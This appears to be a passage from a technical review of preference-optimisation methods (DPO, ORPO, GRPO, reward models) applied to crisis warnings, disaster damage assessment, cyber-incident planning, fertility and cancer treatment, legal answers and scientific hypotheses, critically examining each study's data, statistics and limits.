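In *CrisiText*, Gonella, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write both messages in every preference pair. They assembled more than 400,000 warning messages for 17,771 crisis situations of 13 types, from floods and tornadoes to violent attacks. Most of the situations came from an archive of American emergency alerts and a database of terrorist attacks. GPT-4o-mini split each situation's description into a sequence of events, about six on average, and wrote a warning of up to 300 characters for each.

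The instructions for these warnings drew on expert guidance. Advice on what people should do came from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) website, and advice on tone came from a 2019 study that combined a research review with the views of 17 specialists in emergency messaging.

GPT-4o-mini also wrote three worse versions of every warning. One gave the official advice in a sensational, panic-inducing style. Another kept the calm tone but gave plausible-sounding, subtly wrong advice. The third had both faults. For a landslide risk after heavy rain in Washington State, the good message told people to stay indoors and avoid driving, while the worst one included the phrase "Saturated Ground Chaos!" and suggested soaking up the water around the house with towels.

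Experts influenced these messages through their guidelines but did not choose the preferred message in each pair. Two crisis-communication specialists checked 1,000 of the good messages. They found wrong advice in 5 and made small corrections to 38, which suggests most of the messages were sound.

But the prompt only partly followed the guidelines. The appendix by Gonella and colleagues lists the 2019 study's recommendations, including a recognisable source near the start of the message and words that convey how serious the event is. The prompt for the good messages didn't require a source, and it instructed GPT-4o-mini to avoid words such as "dangerous" and "extreme". A model that learned this preference perfectly might write calmer warnings than the specialists intended.

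Gonella and colleagues also asked crowd workers and two experts to compare good and bad messages. Four crowd workers judged each of 30 pairs, and each expert judged 50 pairs. They chose the good message 94% of the time for tone and 89% for advice. Judgments of tone and advice were not entirely separate. When only the tone was bad, both messages drew their advice from the same FEMA pages, yet people thought the good message gave better advice 80% of the time. When only the advice was bad, they preferred the good message's tone 87% of the time. People's view of one quality may have affected their view of the other, or GPT-4o-mini may have changed more than it was told to.

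### What the bad messages added to training

Gonella and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning used only the good messages. ORPO used the good messages in the same way and added a term for the bad ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}}$$

The added term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}}$ shrinks as the good message becomes more likely relative to the bad one, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The rest of the loss is the same, so the comparison shows fairly directly what the bad messages contributed.

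| Training | Shared words (ROUGE-1) | Similar meaning (BERTScore) |
|---|---|---|
| None, with guidelines and examples in the prompt | 0.305 | 0.675 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.435 | 0.757 |
| ORPO | 0.394 | 0.740 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, with earlier warnings in the prompt | 0.451 | 0.773 |

Both measures score how closely a model's warnings match GPT-4o-mini's good messages, with 1 being a perfect match. This favours supervised fine-tuning, which only trains a model to reproduce such messages. When a larger Llama model judged the warnings, neither method was clearly better. The judge chose ORPO's warnings over those from supervised fine-tuning 49–51% of the time for tone and 51–55% for advice, depending on which kind of bad message the ORPO model had trained on. These percentages are consistent with 300 comparisons each, so even 55% could be due to chance.

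After training on tens of thousands of good examples, the fine-tuned model had probably already learned to avoid most of the faults in the bad messages. It is unlikely to write "Saturated Ground Chaos!", so further training against such messages changes little. The subtly wrong advice should have been more informative, but the version of ORPO trained on it did no better than the others. Chehade and Zhu avoided this problem by taking both plans in each pair from the fine-tuned model.

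The bad messages were more useful for supervised fine-tuning. Gonella and colleagues trained a separate model to turn a bad message into the matching good one. Given the edited message and the three bad versions, the judge picked the edited one 94% of the time for tone and 85% for advice. An emergency office could use a model like this to check warnings that operators have written in a hurry.

No expert or member of the public compared the warnings from the two training methods, and nobody tested whether readers would understand them and act safely. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about which method would produce the better warning in a real emergency.

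### Emergencies that were absent from training

Gonella and colleagues also tested the model on unfamiliar emergencies, but only after supervised fine-tuning, so there is no evidence on whether training on ORPO's preference pairs would carry over to such emergencies. They took three types of emergency (attacks, tornadoes and winter weather), trained the model on two and tested it on the third. One version of the model had the relevant FEMA advice in its prompt during training and testing, and the other did not.

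| Type left out of training | Judge preferred the version with FEMA advice |
|---|---|
| Attack | 74% |
| Winter weather | 71% |
| Tornado | 63% |

The two versions described the threat about equally well but differed in how well they told people what to do. Before any further training, Llama seems to have been better at giving FEMA's tornado advice than the rest of its advice, which may explain why the gap was smaller for tornadoes.

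Adding the FEMA advice to the prompt made almost no difference in the kinds of emergency the model was trained on. The BERTScore was 0.755 with the advice and 0.757 without it. The model had apparently learned the advice from its training examples. An office that tested a system only on these kinds of emergency might wrongly conclude that the advice was unnecessary for new kinds too.

### Pairs that agree about the damage

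In *Towards reliable multimodal disaster severity assessment through preference optimization*, Zhang, Shaik and colleagues (2026) trained models to rate disaster damage from a photograph and its accompanying post on X as severe, mild, or little or none, and to explain the rating in 100–150 words. People helped shape the preference pairs by correcting the explanations, but they did not change the ratings.

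The photographs came from a collection that already had damage ratings. Zhang and colleagues told a large model, Qwen-VL-Max, the correct rating for each one and had it write an explanation. Three trained contributors scored the explanations on their use of evidence, their logic and how natural they sounded. Of 1,571 explanations, 1,284 passed and became examples for supervised fine-tuning. Two reviewers with doctorates and publications on crises rewrote the other 287. Each rewritten explanation became the preferred answer and the original became the rejected one. Training used 229 of these pairs.

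Both answers in a pair give the same correct rating, so DPO has almost nothing to learn about the rating itself. If an answer consists of a rating $L$ followed by an explanation $E$, its log probability splits into two parts:

$$\log p(L, E) = \log p(L) + \log p(E \mid L)$$

Since the rating $L$ is the same in both answers, $\log p(L)$ cancels in the DPO loss, and only the explanations affect the loss. The cancellation isn't exact in practice, because the models often state the rating partway through the explanation or at the end. Even so, no pair has a correct rating in the preferred answer and a wrong one in the rejected answer.

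### Better explanations, but no better ratings

Supervised fine-tuning did improve the ratings, raising the accuracy of the main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 73.6% to 78.3% on 129 test cases. That is only 3.9 percentage points better than always answering "severe", which would have scored 74.4% because 96 of the cases were severe. More usefully, Qwen recognised 10 of the 22 mild cases, up from 2.

Zhang and colleagues tested DPO on 29 other cases, taken from the explanations that had failed the first check. Qwen's accuracy fell from 58.6% to 55.2%, a difference of one case, and InternVL3-8B's stayed at 55.2%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 78.3% in the same table of the paper, because the 29 cases contained a smaller share of severe damage and seem to have been harder.

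The unchanged accuracy hides a shift in the errors. The published accuracy and F1 scores imply these numbers of correct ratings:

| Correct rating | Cases | Qwen before DPO | Qwen after DPO | InternVL before DPO | InternVL after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or none | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Mild | 9 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Severe | 15 | 12 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 29 | 17 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

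After DPO, each model recognised two fewer severe cases. With so few cases this could be chance, but missing severe damage is more dangerous than overestimating damage. Zhang and colleagues' risk measure penalises underestimates more than overestimates. They applied it to supervised fine-tuning but not to DPO, where they considered the test set too small.

They also report a fall from 75.9% to 55.2% for a third model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. All of its rating scores after DPO match Qwen's to two decimal places, probably because of a copying error.

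The results for explanations were better. When people compared Qwen's explanations from before and after DPO on the same 29 cases, they preferred those from after. With Qwen-VL-Max as the judge, the score for how well the explanations justified the rating rose from 4.34 to 4.59 out of 5. That score is weak evidence, because the judge matched people's verdicts on which explanation justified the rating better, or whether the two tied, in only 41% of cases. The explanations from after DPO may also have been favoured partly for their length. Qwen took 7.0 seconds per answer after DPO, up from 4.4, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to longer reasoning.

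An explanation helps an emergency manager check a rating if it points to the right evidence. If the rating is wrong, a more convincing explanation could make the error harder to spot, much as people accepted more wrong answers from the models Wen and colleagues trained. To improve the ratings themselves, the preference pairs would have to include wrong ratings, for instance with a correct "severe" preferred over the model's mistaken "mild".

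### A cyber-incident planner without preference pairs

A planner for responding to cyberattacks suggests that developers can get good results in a specialised field without preference pairs. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025), in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, built it on a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The planner reads security logs and recommends a series of actions. In one ransomware case, the reference response was to disconnect the infected server, look for other infected machines, copy the disk as evidence, wipe it, upgrade the outdated operating systems and restore the data from a backup.

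Hammar and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 68,000 incidents with matching responses and reasoning. When an incident occurs, the system looks up current information about the threat. It then tracks whether the response has completed each of six tasks: containing the attack, assessing it, preserving evidence, removing the attacker, preventing a repeat and restoring service.

The system chooses each action by looking ahead. The model proposes three actions and simulates the rest of the recovery three times for each, predicting after every step which of the six tasks are complete. The estimated recovery time after taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

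$$\tilde{Q}(s,a) \approx 1 + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a, I)\,\tilde{J}(s')$$

where $I$ is the information about the incident, $p(s' \mid s, a, I)$ is the predicted chance of reaching state $s'$, and $\tilde{J}(s')$ is the predicted number of steps from there to full recovery. The system picks the action with the lowest estimate. If the simulated recoveries after one action average six further steps and those after another average eight, it picks the first action.

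The researchers tested the planner on logs from 25 published incidents and 5 false alarms. They measured recovery time in response steps, not hours, and counted an action as two steps if it included unnecessary work.

| System | Recovery time | Failed recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Full planner | 13.46 | 3.0% |
| Without looking up threats | 14.68 | 4.1% |
| Without lookahead | 20.87 | 7.8% |
| Without fine-tuning | 25.68 | 12.6% |
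| Gemini 2.5 | 16.21 | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, full size | 17.09 | 4.5% |
| OpenAI o3 | 17.28 | 4.2% |

The planner's average recovery time was 17% shorter than that of Gemini 2.5, the next best model, and 22% shorter than o3's. With fine-tuning but no lookahead, the planner took longer to recover than all three of the larger models, which date from 2025. Hammar and colleagues did not give those models the same lookahead, so part of the planner's lead may come from lookahead rather than fine-tuning. They also didn't try adding preference pairs, which might have improved the planner further.

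The lookahead has a weakness, because the same model proposes the actions and predicts their results. If it wrongly believes that blocking one address contains an attack, it will both suggest the block and approve it. Hammar and colleagues prove that, with enough simulations and at least one useful action among the candidates, the system will avoid useless actions whenever

$$\delta > 2\eta\,\lVert J\rVert_\infty\big(\lVert\tilde{J}\rVert_\infty + 1\big)$$

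Here $\delta$ is the smallest reduction in expected recovery time that a useful action brings, and $\eta$ is the upper limit on the error in the model's predictions, measured on a scale from 0 to 2. The other two terms are the longest true and predicted values of the expected recovery time from any state. If both are six steps and a useful action saves at least one step, $\eta$ must be below about 0.012, so the predictions would have to be almost perfect. In the experiments, useless actions became rarer as the number of candidates grew, but more slowly than the theory allows. Hammar and colleagues take this as a sign that the conditions did not fully hold. They recommend that a person check the actions in most cases.

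A flood planner could avoid some of this circularity by predicting the results of each action with a flood model, as Chehade and Zhu ranked their plans with a grid simulator. The planner would still depend on the model's accuracy and on someone deciding which results matter most.

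## Treatment decisions in a fertility clinic

Liu, Long and colleagues (2026), working with a university hospital in Chengdu, China, adapted one medical language model in several ways, including DPO and GRPO, and tested each version on infertility cases that doctors had already decided. In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, they report that two specialists preferred a different version from the one that best matched the doctors' recorded decisions.

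The evidence for both parts of what the paper calls an "alignment paradox" is weaker than the name suggests. The more accurate version led by less than half a percentage point on average, and most of the preference for the other version came from one of the two specialists.

### From clues to a treatment plan

The study uses 8,201 patient records from 2020 to 2022. From each record, the model receives the woman's age, weight, body mass index, menstrual cycle, two hormone levels, years of infertility, an ultrasound report and a medical history.

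The model makes five decisions. It classifies the infertility as primary, secondary or other, and writes an initial diagnosis. It also picks one of 11 treatments, one of 12 drug regimens to stimulate the ovaries, and a starting dose of gonadotropin, a hormone that makes several eggs mature at once. Most of the treatments are forms of in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which sperm fertilise eggs in a dish, or intracytoplasmic sperm injection (ICSI), in which laboratory staff inject a single sperm into each egg. The others add genetic testing of the embryos.

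*Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same team, describes a case in which one decision constrained the next. A 26-year-old woman and her partner both carried a harmful gene variant, and they had ended a pregnancy in which the fetus inherited it from both of them. The doctors chose to test the embryos, which required ICSI because stray DNA can contaminate the test. A hormone level suggested that her ovaries might respond weakly, which affected the choice of regimen, and the dose had to produce enough eggs for testing. When a language model explained this case without good examples to follow, it wrote that ordinary IVF would be enough because the man's semen was normal.

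### How the training methods differed

Every version started from OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model based on Llama 3. Liu and colleagues used 6,559 records for supervised fine-tuning. They wanted the model to explain its decisions, but writing thousands of explanations by hand would have cost too much, so they had GPT-4o work backwards from each recorded decision, following six examples that two specialists had prepared. The model therefore learned plausible reasons for each decision, which may differ from the doctor's own.

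In the earlier study, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the explanations. Clinicians rated the explanations' clinical accuracy at 4.18 out of 5 when the model was given carefully chosen examples and 3.85 when it was given none. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, gave almost every explanation a 4, so its scores did not reflect this difference.

The DPO pairs came from 1,678 cases, with extra weight on rare treatments and on those the fine-tuned model tended to confuse. The preferred answer was the recorded decision with GPT-4o's explanation, and the rejected answer was the fine-tuned model's own for the same patient. No clinician compared the two. The DPO loss covers every word of an answer, so the researchers expected the model to learn expert-like reasoning as well as the right decisions. But they included 300 cases in which the fine-tuned model had already chosen the right treatment and regimen. As with the pairs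 for damage reports, the model could learn little beyond wording from these.

GRPO used a verifiable reward based on the records:

$$r = 0.2\,r_{\text{type}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{treatment}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{regimen}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{dose}}$$

The infertility type, treatment and regimen each score 1 if they match the record and 0 otherwise. The dose scores 1 if it is within 25 international units (IU) of the recorded dose, 0.5 if it is within 50 IU, and 0 beyond that. An answer with the right type and treatment, the wrong regimen and a dose 50 IU too high gets a weighted total of 0.2 + 0.3 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.6. The diagnosis and the explanation don't affect the reward, so an invented explanation isn't penalised.

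The fourth version involved no further training. The researchers added treatment guidelines to the fine-tuned model's prompt and told it to use them only when it was unsure.

### Accuracy by decision

All four versions answered the same 821 test cases:

| Decision | Supervised fine-tuning | Guidelines in the prompt | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infertility type | 92.6% | 90.8% | 92.2% | 92.6% |
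| Initial diagnosis, at least one cause right | 87.5% | 87.2% | 41.3% | 89.4% |
| Initial diagnosis, all causes right | 16.1% | 16.1% | 4.6% | 20.3% |
| Treatment | 73.8% | 74.8% | 75.0% | 76.5% |
| Drug regimen | 63.7% | 59.4% | 60.9% | 62.4% |
| Average error in starting dose | 43.9 IU | 48.4 IU | 45.1 IU | 44.9 IU |

Liu and colleagues rank GRPO first because it had the highest average accuracy on type, treatment and regimen, 77.1% against 76.7% for supervised fine-tuning, or 11 more correct decisions out of 2,463. GRPO got 22 more treatments right but 11 fewer regimens, and its doses were slightly worse. Even the gain on treatment was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (P = 0.12). GRPO's lead on diagnosis was larger, although its reward did not include diagnosis and a language model judged which diagnoses matched.

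The whole net gain on treatment came from standard IVF, which was the right answer in 59% of the test cases. The GRPO-trained model correctly recommended standard IVF about 25 more times than the fine-tuned model, but missed about 9 more of the 96 standard ICSI cases. Semen results, which are central to choosing ICSI, appeared only in the free-text history. The researchers suggest that a reward for matching the record may favour common choices when a case is ambiguous.

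DPO chose treatments about as well as the others but got far fewer diagnoses right. In a preprint of the study with the same title, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the length of the answers, because much of the text in each pair was the same and diluted the signal from the parts that mattered. With more training, treatment accuracy fell to 12% after two passes through the pairs, when always answering "standard IVF" would have scored 59%. DPO's loss function may have contributed, because it depends only on the gap between the two answers. Training can widen that gap while making both answers less likely, provided the rejected answer's likelihood falls faster.

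DPO worked better when the two answers in a pair differed in the decision. In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on medical exam questions, pairing the correct answer, as preferred, with a random wrong option, as rejected. Physicians graded the models' open-ended answers against the key. DPO raised accuracy from 28% after supervised fine-tuning to 36% for Llama 3, and from 33% to 40% for Mistral. It also raised Llama's F1 score from 0.58 to 0.74 on classifying whether a physician or a medical assistant should answer a patient's message, measured against one physician's decisions. Preference pairs can therefore improve agreement with experts even when the preferences come from an answer key.

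### What the two specialists preferred

Two specialists in reproductive medicine, both co-authors of the infertility study, reviewed 100 cases without knowing which model had written which answer. They judged only the supervised and GRPO versions. They scored three qualities from 1 to 5 and flagged any irrelevant or false content:

| Criterion | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
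| Diagnostic accuracy | 4.04 | 3.99 | 0.21 |
| Reasoning | 4.17 | 4.08 | 0.07 |
| Treatment feasibility | 4.21 | 4.09 | 0.06 |
| Answers with irrelevant or false content | 18.5% | 15% | Not reported |

None of the differences in scores is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. The preprint reported adjusted P values of 0.048 for reasoning and 0.045 for feasibility from the same average scores. In it, Liu and colleagues concluded that clinicians consistently preferred supervised fine-tuning. For the journal version, they used different statistical tests and called the clinical findings exploratory.

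The specialists showed a clearer preference when they picked the best of three answers, the third of which contained the plan recorded by the patient's own doctor. Supervised fine-tuning received 51.2% of the votes, GRPO 26.2% and the recorded plan 22.6%. Excluding votes for the recorded plan, supervised fine-tuning led GRPO 66% to 34%, a difference Liu and colleagues report as highly significant.

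However, one specialist favoured supervised fine-tuning over GRPO 77.5% of the time and the other only 54%, which on 100 cases is compatible with no preference. A significance test on their combined votes can't show that other specialists would agree. The two gave the same score 41% of the time, less than the 46% or so expected if they had picked scores at random at the study's overall rates. Nearly all the scores were 3, 4 or 5, which left little room to tell good answers from better ones.

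The votes also don't show that the model made better decisions than the doctors. The preprint presented supervised fine-tuning as outperforming the physicians' original decisions, but the journal version warns against that conclusion. According to that version, GPT-4o drafted the reasoning attached to the recorded plans and specialists then edited it. The reviewers therefore never saw how the patient's doctor would have explained the plan.

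### Why accuracy and approval might part

Clinicians may prefer reasoning they can follow, but that alone doesn't explain the votes. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to imitate clear explanations, whereas GRPO rewarded only the decisions, so the explanations could become less clear. However, the recorded plans came with the same kind of explanation that the fine-tuned model had learned to imitate, and they got the fewest votes.

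A study of colorectal cancer shows how far readability can raise a rating. In *An agentic generative large language model for treatment planning of colorectal cancer*, Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe GatorOnco, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO. Five oncologists compared its plans with those of other oncologists and of an untuned Llama model on 79 cases, without knowing who or what had written them:

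| Quality, scored from 1 to 5 | GatorOnco | Oncologists | Untuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 4.46 | 4.19 | 4.22 |
| Completeness | 3.91 | 3.52 | 3.77 |
| Correctness | 4.09 | 4.11 | Significantly lower |
| Safety | 4.22 | 4.22 | 2.72 |

GatorOnco's overall rating was higher than the oncologists', and nearly all of its lead came from readability and completeness. The reviewers did distinguish readability from safety, since they rated Llama's plans about as readable as the oncologists' but much less safe. A single vote for the best answer, as in the fertility study, doesn't separate these qualities. Lyu and colleagues didn't ask the oncologists to judge a version without GRPO, so their study can't show what GRPO added.

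The recorded decisions may also be an imperfect standard. Liu and colleagues point out that several drug regimens can suit the same patient and that the choice varies with the doctor. All the records come from one hospital, and doctors elsewhere might have chosen differently. This variation could explain why the specialists so often passed over the recorded plan, but not why they preferred supervised fine-tuning to GRPO, because the fine-tuned model matched the records better on regimens, the decision with the most room for disagreement. Researchers could test this explanation by asking specialists from several hospitals to decide each case independently and measuring how often they agree with the record.

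Another possibility is that the accuracy measure misses what makes a treatment feasible. It checks each decision separately, so it doesn't measure whether the regimen, dose and treatment make sense together. In the fertility study, feasibility ratings were almost unrelated to whether the decisions matched the record. For supervised fine-tuning, plans with exactly the recorded dose averaged 4.23 and the rest averaged 4.19. For GRPO, the figures were 4.07 and 4.10. Liu and colleagues conclude that the specialists judged each plan as a whole. That may be right, but ratings that were mostly noise would show the same pattern, and the low agreement between the specialists makes noise hard to rule out.

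The study doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because the specialists always saw a plan together with its reasoning. Asking them to judge the plans alone, and then the same plans with the explanations swapped, would have shown the effect of the writing. The researchers also didn't measure outcomes such as pregnancies or dangerous overstimulation of the ovaries. The specialists' votes might predict these outcomes no better than lay users' votes predicted which plans were helpful in Planorama.

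### Clinicians as judges in other specialties

Clinicians don't always prefer supervised fine-tuning to GRPO. In *From Answers to Arguments*, Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on published diagnostic cases from more than 30 specialties. One version learned from ordinary step-by-step explanations and another used GRPO. A third learned by imitation in three stages, first gathering facts and listing possible diagnoses, then defending one and rebutting the others, and finally drawing a conclusion. Clinicians who didn't know which version they were reading judged 50 cases:

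| Training | Automatic reasoning score, Qwen2.5-7B | Clinicians' reasoning score | Correct diagnoses, according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 60.8 | 54.5 | 48.3% |
| GRPO | 73.1 | 61.0 | 51.7% |
| Three-stage supervised fine-tuning | 72.8 | 71.0 | 53.3% |

Here the clinicians rated GRPO above ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the opposite of the fertility result. But they scored the three-stage version 10 points higher than GRPO, although the two had almost the same automatic score and made about the same number of correct diagnoses. This supports the view that clinicians value well-built reasoning for its own sake and that models can learn it by imitation.

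Reinforcement learning can also reward the reasoning directly. In *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to apply psychiatrists' criteria for clinical accuracy, clarity and organisation, and used it in a variant of GRPO. On 1,737 difficult psychiatry questions, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 32.4%, up from 28.3% before training, and outperformed supervised fine-tuning and ordinary GRPO. Three clinicians compared its explanations with the untrained model's on 521 questions. The trained model made fewer clinical errors on 49% and more on 22%, and its explanations were clearer on 64%.

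These clinicians' ratings for clinical accuracy did follow correctness, falling when training turned a right answer into a wrong one. Exam questions have one agreed answer, which probably makes errors easier to spot than in a fertility plan. But the explanations also became clearer on questions that both models got wrong. The clinicians did not judge the versions trained with supervised fine-tuning or ordinary GRPO, so the study can't show which method they would have preferred.

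In *ResidencyRL* (2026), clinicians compared Gemini 3.5 Flash with a version trained further by reinforcement learning in simulated clinical encounters. They preferred the trained version in 88% of 97 cases and found no significant difference in how much the two models fabricated. Together with the psychiatry study, this suggests that GRPO may have lost the specialists' approval in the fertility study more because of the reward used than because of reinforcement learning itself.

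A reward can also allow for more than one acceptable treatment. In *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning*, Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026) treat the recorded treatment as one defensible choice among several. Their model starts with a one-line summary of the patient and has to ask for the rest before it recommends a treatment. A judge model then scores the information it gathered, the treatment and the reasoning from 0 to 5 each, with substantial credit for a clinically equivalent treatment. The basic reward is

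$$r = \frac{r_{\text{info}} + r_{\text{regimen}} + r_{\text{reason}}}{15}$$

with deductions for malformed requests and for never reaching a recommendation.

Ordinary GRPO adds up the scores before it compares attempts. An attempt that scores 5 for information, 1 for treatment and 3 for reasoning earns 0.6, and so does one that scores 1, 5 and 3. A variant called GDPO compares attempts on each score separately before combining the results, so it can distinguish these two attempts. With GDPO, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model earned a reward 19% higher than GPT-5.2's on the same task. The test used the same kind of scoring as the training, which favours the trained model. Chen and colleagues also compared the model with an oncologist and found similar performance, but they used too few cases to show that oncologists would accept its plans.

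## Training on the judgments of lawyers and scientists

Reward models trained on general preferences could barely predict which of two research ideas a scientist would rate higher, while a model trained on scientists' ratings did clearly better. Training on legal material gave smaller and less consistent gains, but a language model rather than lawyers had ranked the answers, so the result is weak evidence of what lawyers' feedback could do.

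Two further studies dealt with research plans and experiments. In one, experts preferred the plans of a model trained on criteria extracted from published papers. In the other, a general-purpose model got better results than experts, but nobody measured whether the experts would have agreed with its choices.

### How LegalRewardBench chose the better answer

*LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a test of 1,331 pairs of answers to questions about Chinese law. The questions range from reciting a statute to predicting a prison sentence and drafting an indictment, and each has a reference answer. About 30 language models answered them. Annotators with legal training then wrote a rubric for each question, listing the points a sound answer must contain.

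A fixed rule scored the answers for a few kinds of task. For example, a predicted sentence length started with 100 points and lost one for every month of error. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the other answers against the rubrics. The researchers paired answers with clearly different scores, and five master's students in law spent 560 hours checking the pairs. A pair stayed in the test only if the student preferred the answer with the higher automatic score.

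One question is about a company that has not paid a 70,000-yuan fine to a local emergency management bureau. The rejected answer lists three steps for the bureau: demand payment, add a daily surcharge at an unspecified rate, and apply to a court. The preferred answer is a single block of text, but it gives the surcharge as 3% a day, capped at the amount of the original fine. A lay reader could easily prefer the neat steps. Neither answer mentions the three-month limit for applying to the court, though the rubric required it.

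Discarding every pair on which the students and the automatic scoring disagreed made the labels more reliable. It also removed the cases in which someone with legal training noticed a fault that Gemini had missed, which would best test whether a reward model had learned specialist judgment. The benchmark therefore probably overstates the accuracy of language-model judges. Even on the remaining pairs, annotators judging the same pair independently agreed only about 79% of the time.

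### General reward models on legal questions

Claude Opus 4.7, prompted to compare the two answers, picked the right one 86.9% of the time, the highest score in the test. The best reward models reached 78%, and several scored below 70%. Huang and colleagues conclude that general preferences hardly transfer to law.

That comparison is unfair to the reward models, which had at most 8 billion parameters. It is more informative to compare each one with the chatbot it was built from:

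| Starting model | Prompted to compare answers | Reward models built from it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 75.7% | 78.1%, 78.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.4% | 67.0%, 68.9%, 70.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.8% | 68.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.2% | 71.4% |

Six of the seven reward models beat their starting model, usually by a few points. Training on general preferences therefore helped in law, but not enough to make up for a weak starting model.

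Better judges also led to slightly better legal answers. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 100 questions from two other legal tests, and ten different judges each picked the best of the four. The average score was 51.0 without selection and 54.3 when Claude Opus 4.5 picked the answers. The ten judges ranked in almost the same order as on LegalRewardBench, but one of the two tests had also supplied some of that benchmark's questions, so the two rankings aren't fully independent.

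### What training on legal pairs added

Huang and colleagues then trained their own reward models on 39,000 pairs of legal answers, most of them based on exam questions. Two models wrote the answers, and GPT-5.2 scored them against a reference answer. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question became a pair, without a lawyer comparing them.

The researchers fitted an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model and separately used GRPO to train a judge model that writes out its verdict, rewarding it for choosing correctly.

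| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 73.0% | 72.6% |
| Written verdict, trained with GRPO | 79.0% | 70.8% |
| No training, reference answer in the prompt | 82.3% | 71.1% |

Training on legal data helped the weaker Qwen2.5-7B with either method, but it helped Qwen3-8B only with GRPO. It had no clear advantage over training on general preference data. The two general reward models built from Qwen3-8B scored about 78%, compared with 73% and 79% for the two legal ones, although the general models may have trained on far more pairs.

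Adding the reference answer to the prompt helped Qwen3-8B more than any training did, partly because the benchmark's rubrics were based on the reference answers. This method is little use in an emergency, because a duty officer who already had the right plan wouldn't need a planner.

Huang and colleagues also had models write their own rubric before comparing two answers. This made little difference for most models, but it lowered Kimi K2.5's accuracy from 80.7% to 71.8%. They suspect that such rubrics focus on general qualities such as clarity and completeness and miss the specific legal point.

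### Scientists rating ideas about their own work

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, collected judgments from specialists. They took 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A language model extracted the puzzle each paper addressed, and 26 models proposed hypotheses without seeing the authors' own. One puzzle was why borrowers repay more reliably when a group shares liability for its members' loans. The paper's authors hypothesised that members monitor and pressure one another.

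The papers' authors then rated up to five of the models' hypotheses from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility (whether someone could design an experiment to test the idea) and probability of being true. This produced 25,139 sets of ratings.

To train a reward model, Bao and colleagues turned the ratings into pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had judged. They used a version of the Bradley-Terry loss that takes account of how far apart the two ratings were. For each quality, the loss for one pair is

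$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l) - \lambda m\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the hypothesis with the higher rating, $y_l$ is the other, $m$ is the difference between their ratings, and $\lambda$ sets how much that difference matters. With $\lambda = 1$, a pair rated 5 and 4 needs a reward gap of 1 to bring the loss down to 0.69, and a pair rated 8 and 3 needs a gap of 5. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training would treat the two pairs alike.

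The reward model, built from Qwen3-14B, was then tested on pairs it had not seen:

| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on biologists' ratings, tested on biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained on social scientists' ratings, tested on social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, all fields | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, comparing ideas directly, all fields | 61% | 59% | 61% |

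Skywork's reward model, one of the two that scored 78% on the legal pairs, did little better than guessing here. One likely reason is that the legal questions have reference answers, so an evaluator with general knowledge can spot many of the errors. Nobody yet knows whether a new hypothesis is right, and a scientist's rating depends more on experience and taste.

Bao and colleagues report that their models beat the strongest baselines by an average of 14 percentage points. Against o4-mini Deep Research, the biology model's advantage is only 3 to 8 points. They give less weight to that comparison because the verdicts of language-model judges changed when the researchers swapped the order of the ideas or reworded the question. When the judges rated each idea separately, they often gave both the same score, which counted as a wrong answer and pushed some results well below 50%. The judges all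 date from 2025, so newer models might do better.

Training on a single field worked best when that field had plenty of data. The biology model was right about feasibility 62% of the time, compared with 57% for a model trained on all four fields. In chemistry, which supplied only 3% of the papers, the specialised model scored 48% and the general one 59%. Ratings from emergency managers are also scarce, so a developer might get better results by combining them with ratings from related specialists than by training on them alone.

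### The comparison with peer reviewers

Scientists disagree with one another about ideas, so an accuracy of 62–69% is better compared with how often they agree than with 100%. Bao and colleagues estimated how often peer reviewers agree, using reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. They took two papers from the same conference and ranked them by the score each had received from its first reviewer. They then checked whether the scores from another pair of reviewers, such as the second reviewer of each paper, gave the same order. The two orders matched 61% of the time.

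The specialised reward models predict a scientist's preference about as well as reviewers predict one another's, or slightly better. The general reward models are less accurate than the reviewers.

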